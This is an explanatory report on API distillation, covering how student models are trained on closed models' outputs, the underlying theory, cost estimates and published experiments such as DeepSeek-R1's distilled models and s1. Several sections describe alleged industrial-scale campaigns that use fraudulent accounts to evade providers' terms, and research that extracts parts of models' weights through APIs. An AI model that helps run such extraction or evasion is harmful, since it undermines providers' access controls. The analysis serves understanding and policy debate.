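# API distillation: how the capabilities of closed AI models spread through their outputs

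## Three ways a closed model's capabilities can spread

API distillation is the training of one AI model on outputs collected from another developer's closed model, which customers can use but cannot download. Builders of open models were already debating in 2022 and 2023 whether the providers' terms allowed this, according to researcher Nathan Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in the newsletter Interconnects. The practice became a public dispute after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025 and OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, and the dispute reached the US Congress in 2026.

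A closed model's abilities can also spread in two older ways: someone steals the model, or its developer publishes it. How API distillation compares with these depends on what a model consists of and how it acquires its abilities.

### Weights, closed models and APIs

A language model is a large network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces useful text. Everything the trained model can do depends on the weights and a comparatively short program for running them. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model.

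Most frontier AI companies sell access to their models without releasing the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that accepts text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The hidden procedure may involve several models and other software that runs before and after them, so a customer sees only what the whole system returns. Programs use such a system through an API (application programming interface), which takes requests and returns outputs automatically, thousands at a time if the customer pays for them.

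An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. By the same paper's definition, the developer must also supply the code needed to run the model and the tokenizer, which splits text into the short units, called tokens, that the model processes. The user can then compute the probability the model gives to every possible next token. Closed systems mostly hide these probabilities. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most open-weight models do not qualify as "open source", the name people often give them, because their developers withhold the training data and the training process.

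### How a model gets its abilities

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the public internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Many developers add mid-training, a shorter period of next-token prediction on a smaller, selected collection with a high share of material such as mathematics, code and worked reasoning.

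In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then trains on example prompts paired with good responses and learns to predict the responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Models trained this way on hard problems tend to write out long step-by-step reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Providers usually hide the trace or show only a summary.

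A developer can use another company's outputs at most of these points. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, lists four uses: generating new training examples, supplying reasoning traces, cleaning up existing data, and grading a student's attempts during RL. Lambert thinks the first two matter most. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says the important step happens at SFT and mid-training, with SFT datasets of roughly a million prompts, and considers the strongest closed models too expensive and too noisy to be much use as RL graders. RL is also usually on-policy, meaning the student learns from its own attempts, so the developer has to generate those attempts with its own model and chips. Text from another model is off-policy and cannot replace them.

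SFT still affects what RL can achieve. As CNAS explains, a model that is stronger after SFT can solve more of the problems it is given during RL, so it has more successes to learn from. A modest amount of text from a closed model, used during SFT, could therefore have a larger effect later, though experiments are needed to show how much larger.

### The three routes

**Theft of weights.** An intruder or an employee copies the file that contains the model's weights. For a leading model, the file is probably several terabytes, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), which makes removing it difficult but possible. The thief then has the model itself and can modify it freely, without having spent the months and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train it.

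**Open release.** The developer publishes the weights, and everyone who downloads them has the complete model, as a thief would. The developer can choose when to release the model and test it first, but cannot undo the release, which Tse and colleagues call "one-directional". They also note that the developer can no longer see how people use the model. Users can remove its safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or limit dangerous help.

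**API distillation.** The recipient sends prompts to a closed model, the teacher, and trains a different model, the student, on the responses. The recipient ends up with a collection of texts and a student that has some of the teacher's abilities. The teacher's weights never leave the provider's servers, and Sokhansanj (2026) stresses in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the teacher remains a black box to the recipient. According to Toner, distillation cannot copy an entire model, but it can let a developer speed up or skip some phases of training.

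The recipient fully controls the student model's weights and may publish them. Anyone can then download a model with some or all of the closed model's abilities, without the original developer having decided to release them.

### A small distillation run

Suppose a small company wants to use a closed model to improve its own open-weight model, which is weak at mathematics. It starts with 1,000 competition-style problems whose final answers it knows (all numbers here are invented). It sets aside another 200 problems for testing and checks that none of them is a reworded version of one of the 1,000.

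A short program sends each of the 1,000 problems to the closed model's API four times, asks for full working, and stores the 4,000 replies. If the replies average 1,500 tokens, the company collects six million tokens, which cost $60 at $10 per million.

The company then filters the replies, discarding any that have a wrong final answer, break off midway or skip the working. This leaves no replies for 80 problems, which the teacher never solved. For each of the other 920, the company keeps the clearest correct solution. If it didn't have known answers to check against, it could keep the answer that came up most often in the four tries, but that would let through any mistake the teacher makes consistently.

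The company then fine-tunes the student on the 920 solutions. At each point in a solution the student has the problem and the text so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure raises the probability of the token that the teacher actually wrote. In symbols, for a problem *x* and a solution made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, and so on, it adjusts the weights to reduce

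−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the student's probability and the sum runs over all the tokens of the solution. The student gets no information about which other tokens the teacher considered likely. This is a real difference from the method that first carried the name. "Knowledge distillation", which Google researchers introduced in 2015, trained the student to match the teacher's whole spread of probabilities. Lambert notes that APIs do not reveal enough for that, and describes today's practice as training on synthetic data.

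Finally, the company tests the student on the 200 problems it kept back. The student solved 80 of them (40%) before fine-tuning and now solves 116 (58%). The teacher solves 170 (85%).

A thousand examples is a small but realistic number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on about that many. The example leaves out how often this kind of training goes wrong. Lambert reports many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. Groups that publish their reasoning data have also had trouble using the strongest models as teachers, and the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model.

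### Gap recovered

A gain of 18 points means little until one knows how far the student had to go. "Gap recovered", written *r*, divides the gain by the distance between teacher and untrained student on the same test:

*r* = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

For the invented run, *r* = (58 − 40) / (85 − 40) = 18/45 = 0.4, so the student closed two fifths of the gap to its teacher. A value of 0 means that the student did not improve, 1 means that it caught up, and a negative value means that training made it worse. The value can also exceed 1, because a student can overtake its teacher, especially if it gets further training. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus.

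The figure of 0.4 applies to one test and does not mean that the student has 40% of the teacher's ability. Both the 920 solutions and the test covered only competition mathematics. If the same student scored 30 on a programming test before training and 31 after, and the teacher scored 75, *r* would be 1/45, or about 0.02. Models' abilities are already uneven, and Lambert calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged" too. An average over many tests helps only if the tests resemble the work one cares about, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that scores on standard tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

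When the gap between student and teacher is small, luck can also easily distort *r*. If the student starts at 93% and the teacher scores 97%, a rise to 95% gives *r* = 0.5, but on a 200-problem test that rise is only four more problems solved.

*r* also doesn't separate the teacher's contribution from the effect of extra training. If the company had fine-tuned the same student on 920 textbook solutions and reached 50%, only 8 of the 18 points would be due to the closed model. Attributing the gain to the teacher requires a comparison like this, which reports about commercial models almost never include.

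### Permitted use, forbidden use and the word "attack"

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Google does with its Gemini Flash series. OpenAI sells tools that let customers distil its models into custom versions. Academics train models on the outputs of commercial ones for research. According to Toner, the industry largely accepts this as long as the result does not compete with the provider's product.

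Providers' terms of service generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, but providers have rarely enforced this rule. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert describes the whole area as grey. When Elon Musk was asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly" and said that AI companies generally do this to one another.

A distillation campaign goes further by collecting outputs at scale, in an organised way and against the provider's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese developers did this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Single requests can look harmless, but Anthropic says it recognises a campaign by patterns such as tens of thousands of near-identical prompts from coordinated accounts, all aimed at one valuable skill.

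Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) defines a "distillation attack" as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without the developer's authorisation. Others prefer the term "adversarial distillation", but their definitions differ. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contrasts it with distillation inside a company or under a permissive licence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* applies it to any systematic and unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to improve another model. CNAS reserves it for distillation on behalf of foreign adversaries of the United States or firms under their jurisdiction, which would exclude one American company distilling another's model.

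Lambert objects to the term "distillation attack" because it associates a standard technique with misconduct, when the misconduct is getting around an API's limits. Lambert would call that conduct "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into giving what its developer meant it to withhold) or "abuse". Lambert argues that if the association persists, lawmakers may write rules that harm academics and small developers most. Much of the industry shares the worry about regulation. eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* reports that more than 60 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter that warned against premature restrictions on open-weight models and called distillation a widely used technique. Anthropic did not sign. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and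 FBI, calls distillation legitimate and useful but condemns a "malicious" form of it.

Lambert is right to separate the technique from the misconduct, but "jailbreaking" is too narrow a term for the misconduct. A company could open thousands of accounts under false names and ask only ordinary questions. Sokhansanj more usefully separates training on outputs, breaking a provider's terms and evading its access controls. Under American law, the last is the most likely to be illegal.

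### What the evidence has to settle

The direct way to measure how much ability passes from teacher to student would be to train the same commercial model twice, with and without the closed model's outputs. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the models nor the data, and that isolating the effect would take training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The available evidence comes instead from smaller experiments, companies' accusations and disclosures, and comparisons of released models.

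The answer affects whether the weights are still worth guarding. If *r* were close to 1 for most abilities, at a price many developers could pay, securing the weights would give their owner little more than a head start. If *r* were low, or high for only a few skills, someone who stole the weights would still gain a great deal that a customer could not.

Distillation also matters for open releases, which are usually judged by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond what would exist without them. That risk is smaller if rivals can distil a closed model and publish the result within months. But anyone can also use an open-weight model as a teacher model, querying it without limit or supervision, so publishing one may itself speed up the spread of capabilities.

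## What a model's outputs can carry, in theory

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. Someone who knew all those probabilities would know exactly how the model behaves, but not its weights. API customers usually see only individual replies, each drawn at random according to those probabilities, so the theory of distillation is largely about how much a student model can recover from such samples.

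### Learning from probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked mainly with classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier computes a score *z*ᵢ, called a logit, for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The student trains to match the teacher's probabilities at a high temperature, so that small differences between the probabilities of unlikely classes still affect its training.

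Those small differences are useful because the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers carry information. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot. A student trained only on the label "BMW" does not get this information.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained only on the correct labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74 errors, which closed about 91% of the gap. However, the smaller network had no protection against overfitting when it made 146 errors, and some other form of protection might also have helped it.

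They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected a single number that had made its probability for "3" too low on every image. They chose the correction using the test itself, which slightly inflates the result. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

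### Learning from text

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, extended the method to whole sentences, using machine translation. With *p*_T for the teacher's probabilities and *p*_S for the student's, the loss for a source sentence *x* is

*L* = −Σ *p*_T(*y*|*x*) log *p*_S(*y*|*x*),

where the sum runs over every possible translation *y*. No computer can add up that many terms. Kim and Rush therefore kept just one translation per sentence, approximately the one the teacher thought most likely, and trained the student on it. In one German–English test, this translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. A student with two layers of 500 units nevertheless roughly matched a teacher with four layers of 1,000.

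Kim and Rush mention another option, which is to draw translations from the teacher at random. This is close to what an API customer does. The sum above is the average of −log *p*_S(*y*|*x*) over such draws, and it splits into two parts:

−E[log *p*_S(*y*|*x*)] = −E[log *p*_T(*y*|*x*)] + E[log (*p*_T(*y*|*x*) / *p*_S(*y*|*x*))]
= H(*p*_T) + KL(*p*_T‖*p*_S)

H is the teacher's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its replies are, and the student cannot affect it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Reducing the average loss on the teacher's text therefore means moving the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The token-by-token loss in the small distillation run above is this loss for a single reply, because the log-probability of a reply is the sum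 of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The teacher's entropy is 0.802 and the divergence is 0.085, so the average loss is their sum, 0.887. A customer who sees one sampled token gets a loss of 0.69, 1.20 or 1.61, depending on the token. The average of these losses over many samples is close to 0.887, although no single loss is. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a sampled token as giving an unbiased one-sample estimate of the divergence.

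So training on sampled text has the same target as training on the full probabilities, but with more noise. The noise is worst for rare tokens. If the teacher gives a token a probability of one in a million, a customer needs about a million samples at that point in the text to see it once, while someone with access to the probabilities can read the number directly. The student that recognised 3s without having seen one relied on small probabilities like this.

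*Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) reports a test with small language models in which a student reached a given loss in fewer training steps by matching a larger model's probabilities than by training on the actual next tokens. The reduction was greatest where the text was least predictable. The test used ordinary web text, not text sampled from the larger model, so it shows only indirectly what an API customer loses without access to the probabilities.

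### What breaks the equivalence

The derivation assumes that the customer sees everything the teacher writes, which is false when the provider hides the reasoning trace. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that OpenAI returns only summaries of the traces for its o-series models, and that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. A student trained on the answers alone learns which answers are likely for a question, but not the intermediate steps that led to them. A student trained on the summaries learns to write summaries, not the reasoning the teacher used to solve the problem.

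The average also depends on the prompts. A student that matches the teacher perfectly on competition mathematics may still handle a legal contract differently. Libon and colleagues distinguish a customer's query budget, the number of API calls, from the data budget, the number of different prompts. In the invented run these were 4,000 and 1,000. Repeating a prompt reduces the noise for that prompt but reveals nothing about any other. Good prompts are also costly to produce in bulk, so the data budget can run out while the customer still has money for more calls.

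How the training text is sampled also matters, because the student moves towards the distribution the text came from. A provider can therefore distort the teacher's sampling in ways that harm students. The invented company used the same effect to its advantage when it discarded wrong answers, which is one way for a student to overtake its teacher. It was training the student on the teacher's distribution over *correct* solutions, which is better than the teacher's full distribution.

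Finally, the student may be too small to reproduce the teacher's distribution with any setting of its weights, in which case the divergence cannot reach zero however much text the customer buys. This form of the divergence also heavily penalises a student for giving low probability to text the teacher often produces, so a small student tends to spread its probability over replies that it cannot produce well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "small model learnability gap", in which small students learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long traces.

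### Compounding error

A student trained on the teacher's text learns what to do in situations the teacher gets into. Once the student makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation its training examples don't cover, and another mistake becomes more likely.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses this problem for systems that learn by copying an expert. If the student errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert encounters, its total loss over *T* steps can exceed the expert's by up to *T*²ε, where the loss at each step is at most 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) adds that the extra loss grows this fast on some problems.

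*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple argument for why the loss grows with the square of *T*. The probability that the first error comes at step *t* is ε(1−ε)^(*t*−1). If the student never recovers, it loses all *T*−*t*+1 steps from that point on. Weighting these losses by their probabilities and adding them up gives an expected loss of about ε*T*²/2 steps, as long as ε*T* is small. The table uses an error rate of one in a thousand.

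| Steps in the task | Steps lost if each error costs one step | Steps lost if the first error ruins the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 |

A student that is right on 99.9% of steps thus loses, on average, about 5% of a 100-step task but 37% of a 1,000-step task. Most real tasks fall somewhere between the last two columns, because people and programs can often notice an error and undo it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell show that the loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps, *T*, if the expert could recover from any of the student's errors within a few steps. But that result uses the student's error rate in situations the student itself gets into, and a fixed collection of the teacher's text does not train it for those. The usual remedy is to train the student on its own attempts.

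A serious objection to the pessimistic reading is that the *T*² result takes the error rate per step as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) ask how low training can push that rate, using the same log-probability loss as SFT. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they bound the chance that the student departs from the expert at any point in a run. That chance falls with the number of example runs, whatever their length, so the quadratic growth in error disappears. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the student worse relative to the expert. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear.

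This result depends on the student being able to represent the expert. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study what happens when it can't, and give distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example. Next-token training can then produce a student that gets worse as its outputs get longer, even when different weights would have made the same network a good copy. They also prove that no variant of the training objective can fully avoid this if it still adds up losses token by token. Foster and colleagues' result is therefore reassuring for a student about as large as its teacher, but much less so for a small one.

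Long agent tasks, in which a model acts through tools such as a browser or a command line, are the hardest case. In plain text, the context changes one token at a time. *SOD* (2026) points out that a wrong tool call adds a whole block of outside text to the context, perhaps an error message that the teacher never triggered. Each additional failure moves the student further from anything in its training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) warns that this can happen even when that data contains many successful demonstrations.

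An experiment in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) supports this. Students trained on the teacher's runs did better than students trained on their own runs when both started a task from the beginning. The advantage largely vanished when both resumed from histories that already contained mistakes (100 per test). The teacher's runs had made the students better at the task but not at recovering from mistakes.

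### Copying behaviour and recovering weights

A student could behave exactly like its teacher and still have different weights, because different networks can produce the same outputs. Recovering the teacher's weights through an API is a separate problem, and researchers have made only limited progress on it.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Since *h* is much smaller than the vocabulary, the logits for different prompts are all combinations of the same *h* patterns. Anyone who collects the logits for more than *h* prompts can count the patterns to find *h*, the model's width, and then reconstruct the layer up to an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. The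 API did not return all the logits, but customers could raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens and see some of the resulting probabilities, which was enough to work out the rest. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently used the same weakness to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

One layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model on which Carlini and colleagues tested the method, the last layer has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, about 0.4% of the total. They saw "no obvious methodology" for extending the method beyond one layer. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the method.

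Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most providers now show at most the probability of the token the model produced. Using that probability and response times, Ellis and colleagues could still estimate a model's width with an average error of 23%, and its depth and number of weights to within about 53% for models above three billion weights. The estimates required more than 200 billion tokens per model, and the method recovered none of the weights themselves.

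Methods that recover more need much more access. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) reconstructed a complete block with about a million weights. Language models stack dozens of these blocks. They built the block themselves, so they could feed it any numbers and read its full numerical output. A text API accepts and returns only tokens, and a frontier model's blocks are far larger and feed into one another.

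### Tokens and prices

Two cases indicate how much data copying behaviour can involve. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones with 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts at around 4 billion tokens in total. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developers Moonshot and MiniMax collected 3.4 million and 13 million exchanges with Claude, respectively. Writing in Interconnects, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates a combined total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the supervised fine-tuning dataset of Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, had 20 billion.

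Prices vary several-fold between models, so the table gives the cost at three illustrative average prices.

| | $1 per million tokens | $10 per million | $25 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation, 4 billion tokens | $4,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Two alleged campaigns, low estimate (150 billion) | $150,000 | $1.5 million | $3.75 million |
| Two alleged campaigns, high estimate (400 billion) | $400,000 | $4 million | $10 million |

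The R1 row is hypothetical because DeepSeek used its own model as the teacher and paid no API fees. It also covers only the examples in the training set. A customer who had to generate four replies for each one worth keeping would pay four times as much.

The length of an exchange matters most for the alleged campaigns, and Lambert's range is an assumption. Lambert also does not separate the tokens customers send from those the model writes, which usually cost more. This matters a lot in agent work, where the program often resends the whole history at every step. Suppose an exchange has 20,000 tokens, of which the model writes only 2,000, and the provider charges $2 per million tokens for input and $10 for output. The 16.4 million exchanges then cost about $0.9 million, compared with $3.3 million if every token cost $10. Of their 328 billion tokens, only 33 billion are new text from the teacher.

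The price of the tokens alone would not stop a well-funded developer, since even the highest figure in the table is well below the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to train. That figure leaves out the cost of the prompts, the failed experiments, the training of the student and any RL afterwards, which together may well cost more than the API bill.

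## Experiments on training with answers and reasoning traces

Researchers have measured how much ability a teacher model's outputs pass on by fine-tuning open-weight student models on them and testing the students. The early experiments used plain answers, which passed on little except style. Later ones used reasoning traces, and some of their students did almost as well in mathematics as much larger teachers.

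### Imitating ChatGPT's answers

In 2023 several groups fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's open-weight model, on outputs from OpenAI's models. The best-known results were Stanford's Alpaca and a chatbot called Vicuna, whose developers claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality when GPT-4 judged the answers. Many people in the industry came to believe that closed models would soon have no advantage.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's replies, which they collected from public websites and chat servers without using the API. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the fine-tuned models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' replies as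 equal or better.

However, on standard tests of factual knowledge, programming and a broad range of subjects, the student models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. Training on more ChatGPT text did not improve their scores, but starting from a larger model did.

The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, while the student did so 81% of the time. A second reply from ChatGPT used a list in 83% of these cases. In one example, the student explained a machine-learning algorithm with ChatGPT's structure and confident tone but got the content completely wrong.

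Gudibande and colleagues also trained students on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The table shows scores on that test and the gap recovered, *r*. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Student | Before | After general conversations | *r* | After questions like the test's | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | −0.50 | 22 | 0.36 |
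| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | −0.45 | 27 | 0.64 |

Both effects may come partly from the form of the answers. The test counts exact matches, so learning to chat lowers a student's score, while learning to reply in a few words raises it. The 6,000 questions also seem too few to have taught many of the facts in the test. The students may mostly have become better at stating facts they already had from pretraining, and Gudibande and colleagues see fine-tuning mainly as a way to draw out such knowledge. They concluded that matching ChatGPT in all areas would require either a stronger starting model or a collection of outputs closer in size to a pretraining dataset.

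Their conclusion applied to weak students and short answers, and both changed within two years. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, solved much harder problems by writing out long reasoning before answering. OpenAI hid that reasoning, but Google's Gemini, Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek's R1 made their traces visible, so others could train on them, as Guha, Marten and colleagues point out in *OpenThoughts* (2025). The students had also improved. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which many of the later experiments used, could solve 84% of a standard set of competition problems before any distillation.

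### DeepSeek-R1's distilled students

DeepSeek published six distilled models alongside R1 and described their training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek owned the teacher, so it had the complete traces. (Whether R1 had itself learned from OpenAI's outputs is a separate dispute.)

To make the training set, DeepSeek took an intermediate version of R1, after the first of its two main stages of RL, and had it attempt each of many problems several times. DeepSeek kept only the correct attempts. A program could check answers that had a fixed form, and for some other problems DeepSeek's general model V3 compared the attempt with a reference answer. DeepSeek then removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 examples. It added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, many of them from V3's training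 data. Mathematics and programming made up three quarters of the final examples and 92% of the tokens. Creating the data took about 5,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek priced at $10,000.

The students were existing Qwen and Llama models. DeepSeek trained them on the 800,000 examples for two or three passes, without RL. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on four tests: AIME 2024, an American high-school competition with 30 problems; MATH-500, 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty; GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions; and LiveCodeBench, programming problems.

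| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671B) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
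| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, RL only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, then a leading closed model, but did much worse on science questions and programming. Scores rose steeply with student size up to 14 billion parameters and slowly after that.

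DeepSeek gives no scores for the students before distillation. For the 32B model there is an approximate baseline, because Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, report that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores 26.7 on AIME, 84.0 on MATH-500 and 49.0 on GPQA. On AIME this gives

*r* = (72.6 − 26.7) / (79.8 − 26.7) = 45.9 / 53.1 = 0.86,

and the same calculation gives 0.77 on MATH-500 and 0.58 on GPQA. DeepSeek started from the plain pretrained model, not the Instruct version, which has had further training to follow instructions, so the true baseline may be different. The teacher's scores are also those of the finished R1, while most of the reasoning examples came from the intermediate version.

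For the "RL only" row, DeepSeek compared distillation with RL by training the same Qwen 32B model for more than 10,000 RL steps on mathematics, programming and science problems, without a teacher's text. The resulting model scored lower than the distilled student by 25.6 points on AIME, 17.0 on LiveCodeBench, 7.1 on GPQA and 2.7 on MATH-500. Measured from the approximate baseline above, RL alone would have closed 38% of the gap to R1 on AIME.

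For a developer with a mid-sized model and access to a strong teacher's traces, distillation was thus clearly the better first step. However, DeepSeek expected that adding RL after distillation would improve the students substantially, and left that work to others. The teacher, which has about 20 times as many weights as the student, also got its reasoning ability from RL. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger pretrained models and more RL.

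### A thousand examples or a million

Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on only 1,000 examples. Their teacher was Gemini Flash Thinking, a closed model whose API returned its reasoning traces at the time. They began with 59,029 questions, most of them in mathematics, and had Gemini answer each one. They discarded badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then selected 1,000 of the remaining examples across 50 subject areas, favoring long traces.

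Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The student solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before fine-tuning and 15 afterwards, while Gemini solved 18, so *r* = 7/10 = 0.7. The test is so short that each additional problem changes *r* by 0.1. The student's score also rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500 and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA. It solved two more AIME problems when the researchers added the word "Wait" to keep it from finishing its reasoning early, but that gain came from longer thinking and not from the teacher.

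Choosing the 1,000 examples at random, only for length, or only for variety reduced AIME results by about 30% on average. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the original 1,000. The teacher model was easy to replace. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the follow-up s1.1 models used traces from R1 instead of Gemini, and Muennighoff and colleagues call the result better.

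Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, got a similar result with fewer than 920 examples. Their student model performed notably better than the model it started from, and it beat models trained with RL alone from the same kind of starting point.

Guha and colleagues, on the other hand, found that more data kept helping. They ran over 1,000 experiments on a 7B student, most with 31,600 examples, and scores rose steadily as they increased the number of examples from 316 to 31,600. They then trained a final model, OpenThinker3-7B, on 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B. It averaged 55.3% over 12 tests, against 42.9% for DeepSeek's distilled 7B model.

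The size of the student explains much of the disagreement. Bespoke Labs trained a 32B and a 7B model on about 17,000 R1 traces. The 32B model scored 63.3% on AIME, but the 7B model scored only 14.3%. Guha and colleagues' successive 7B models scored 29.3% with 114,000 examples, 60.7% with about a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million. However, the choice of questions also improved between models, and the last model had a different teacher. A strong 32B model can apparently learn a lot from a few well-chosen examples, while a 7B model needs many more.

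These experiments also qualify the earlier point that the supply of good prompts limits what a customer can learn. When the total number of science examples stayed the same, student models learned about as much from a few questions with 16 answers each as from many questions with one answer each. A customer with few good prompts can therefore learn much more from them by requesting several answers to each.

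Differences in how two groups run a test can apparently change a score as much as distillation does, so comparisons between papers need care. Guha and colleagues report that OpenThinker3 beat DeepSeek's 7B student by 20.5 points on GPQA. But they measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2%, while DeepSeek reports 49.1%. With DeepSeek's figure, the lead is only 4.6 points. The same problem affects the *r* values for DeepSeek's 32B student, which combine scores from two papers.

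### Teaching a skill or drawing one out

These gains may come from methods the student learned from the traces, such as working at length, checking its steps and starting again when something fails. Or the student may have already picked up these methods in pretraining, and training on the traces only gets it to use them.

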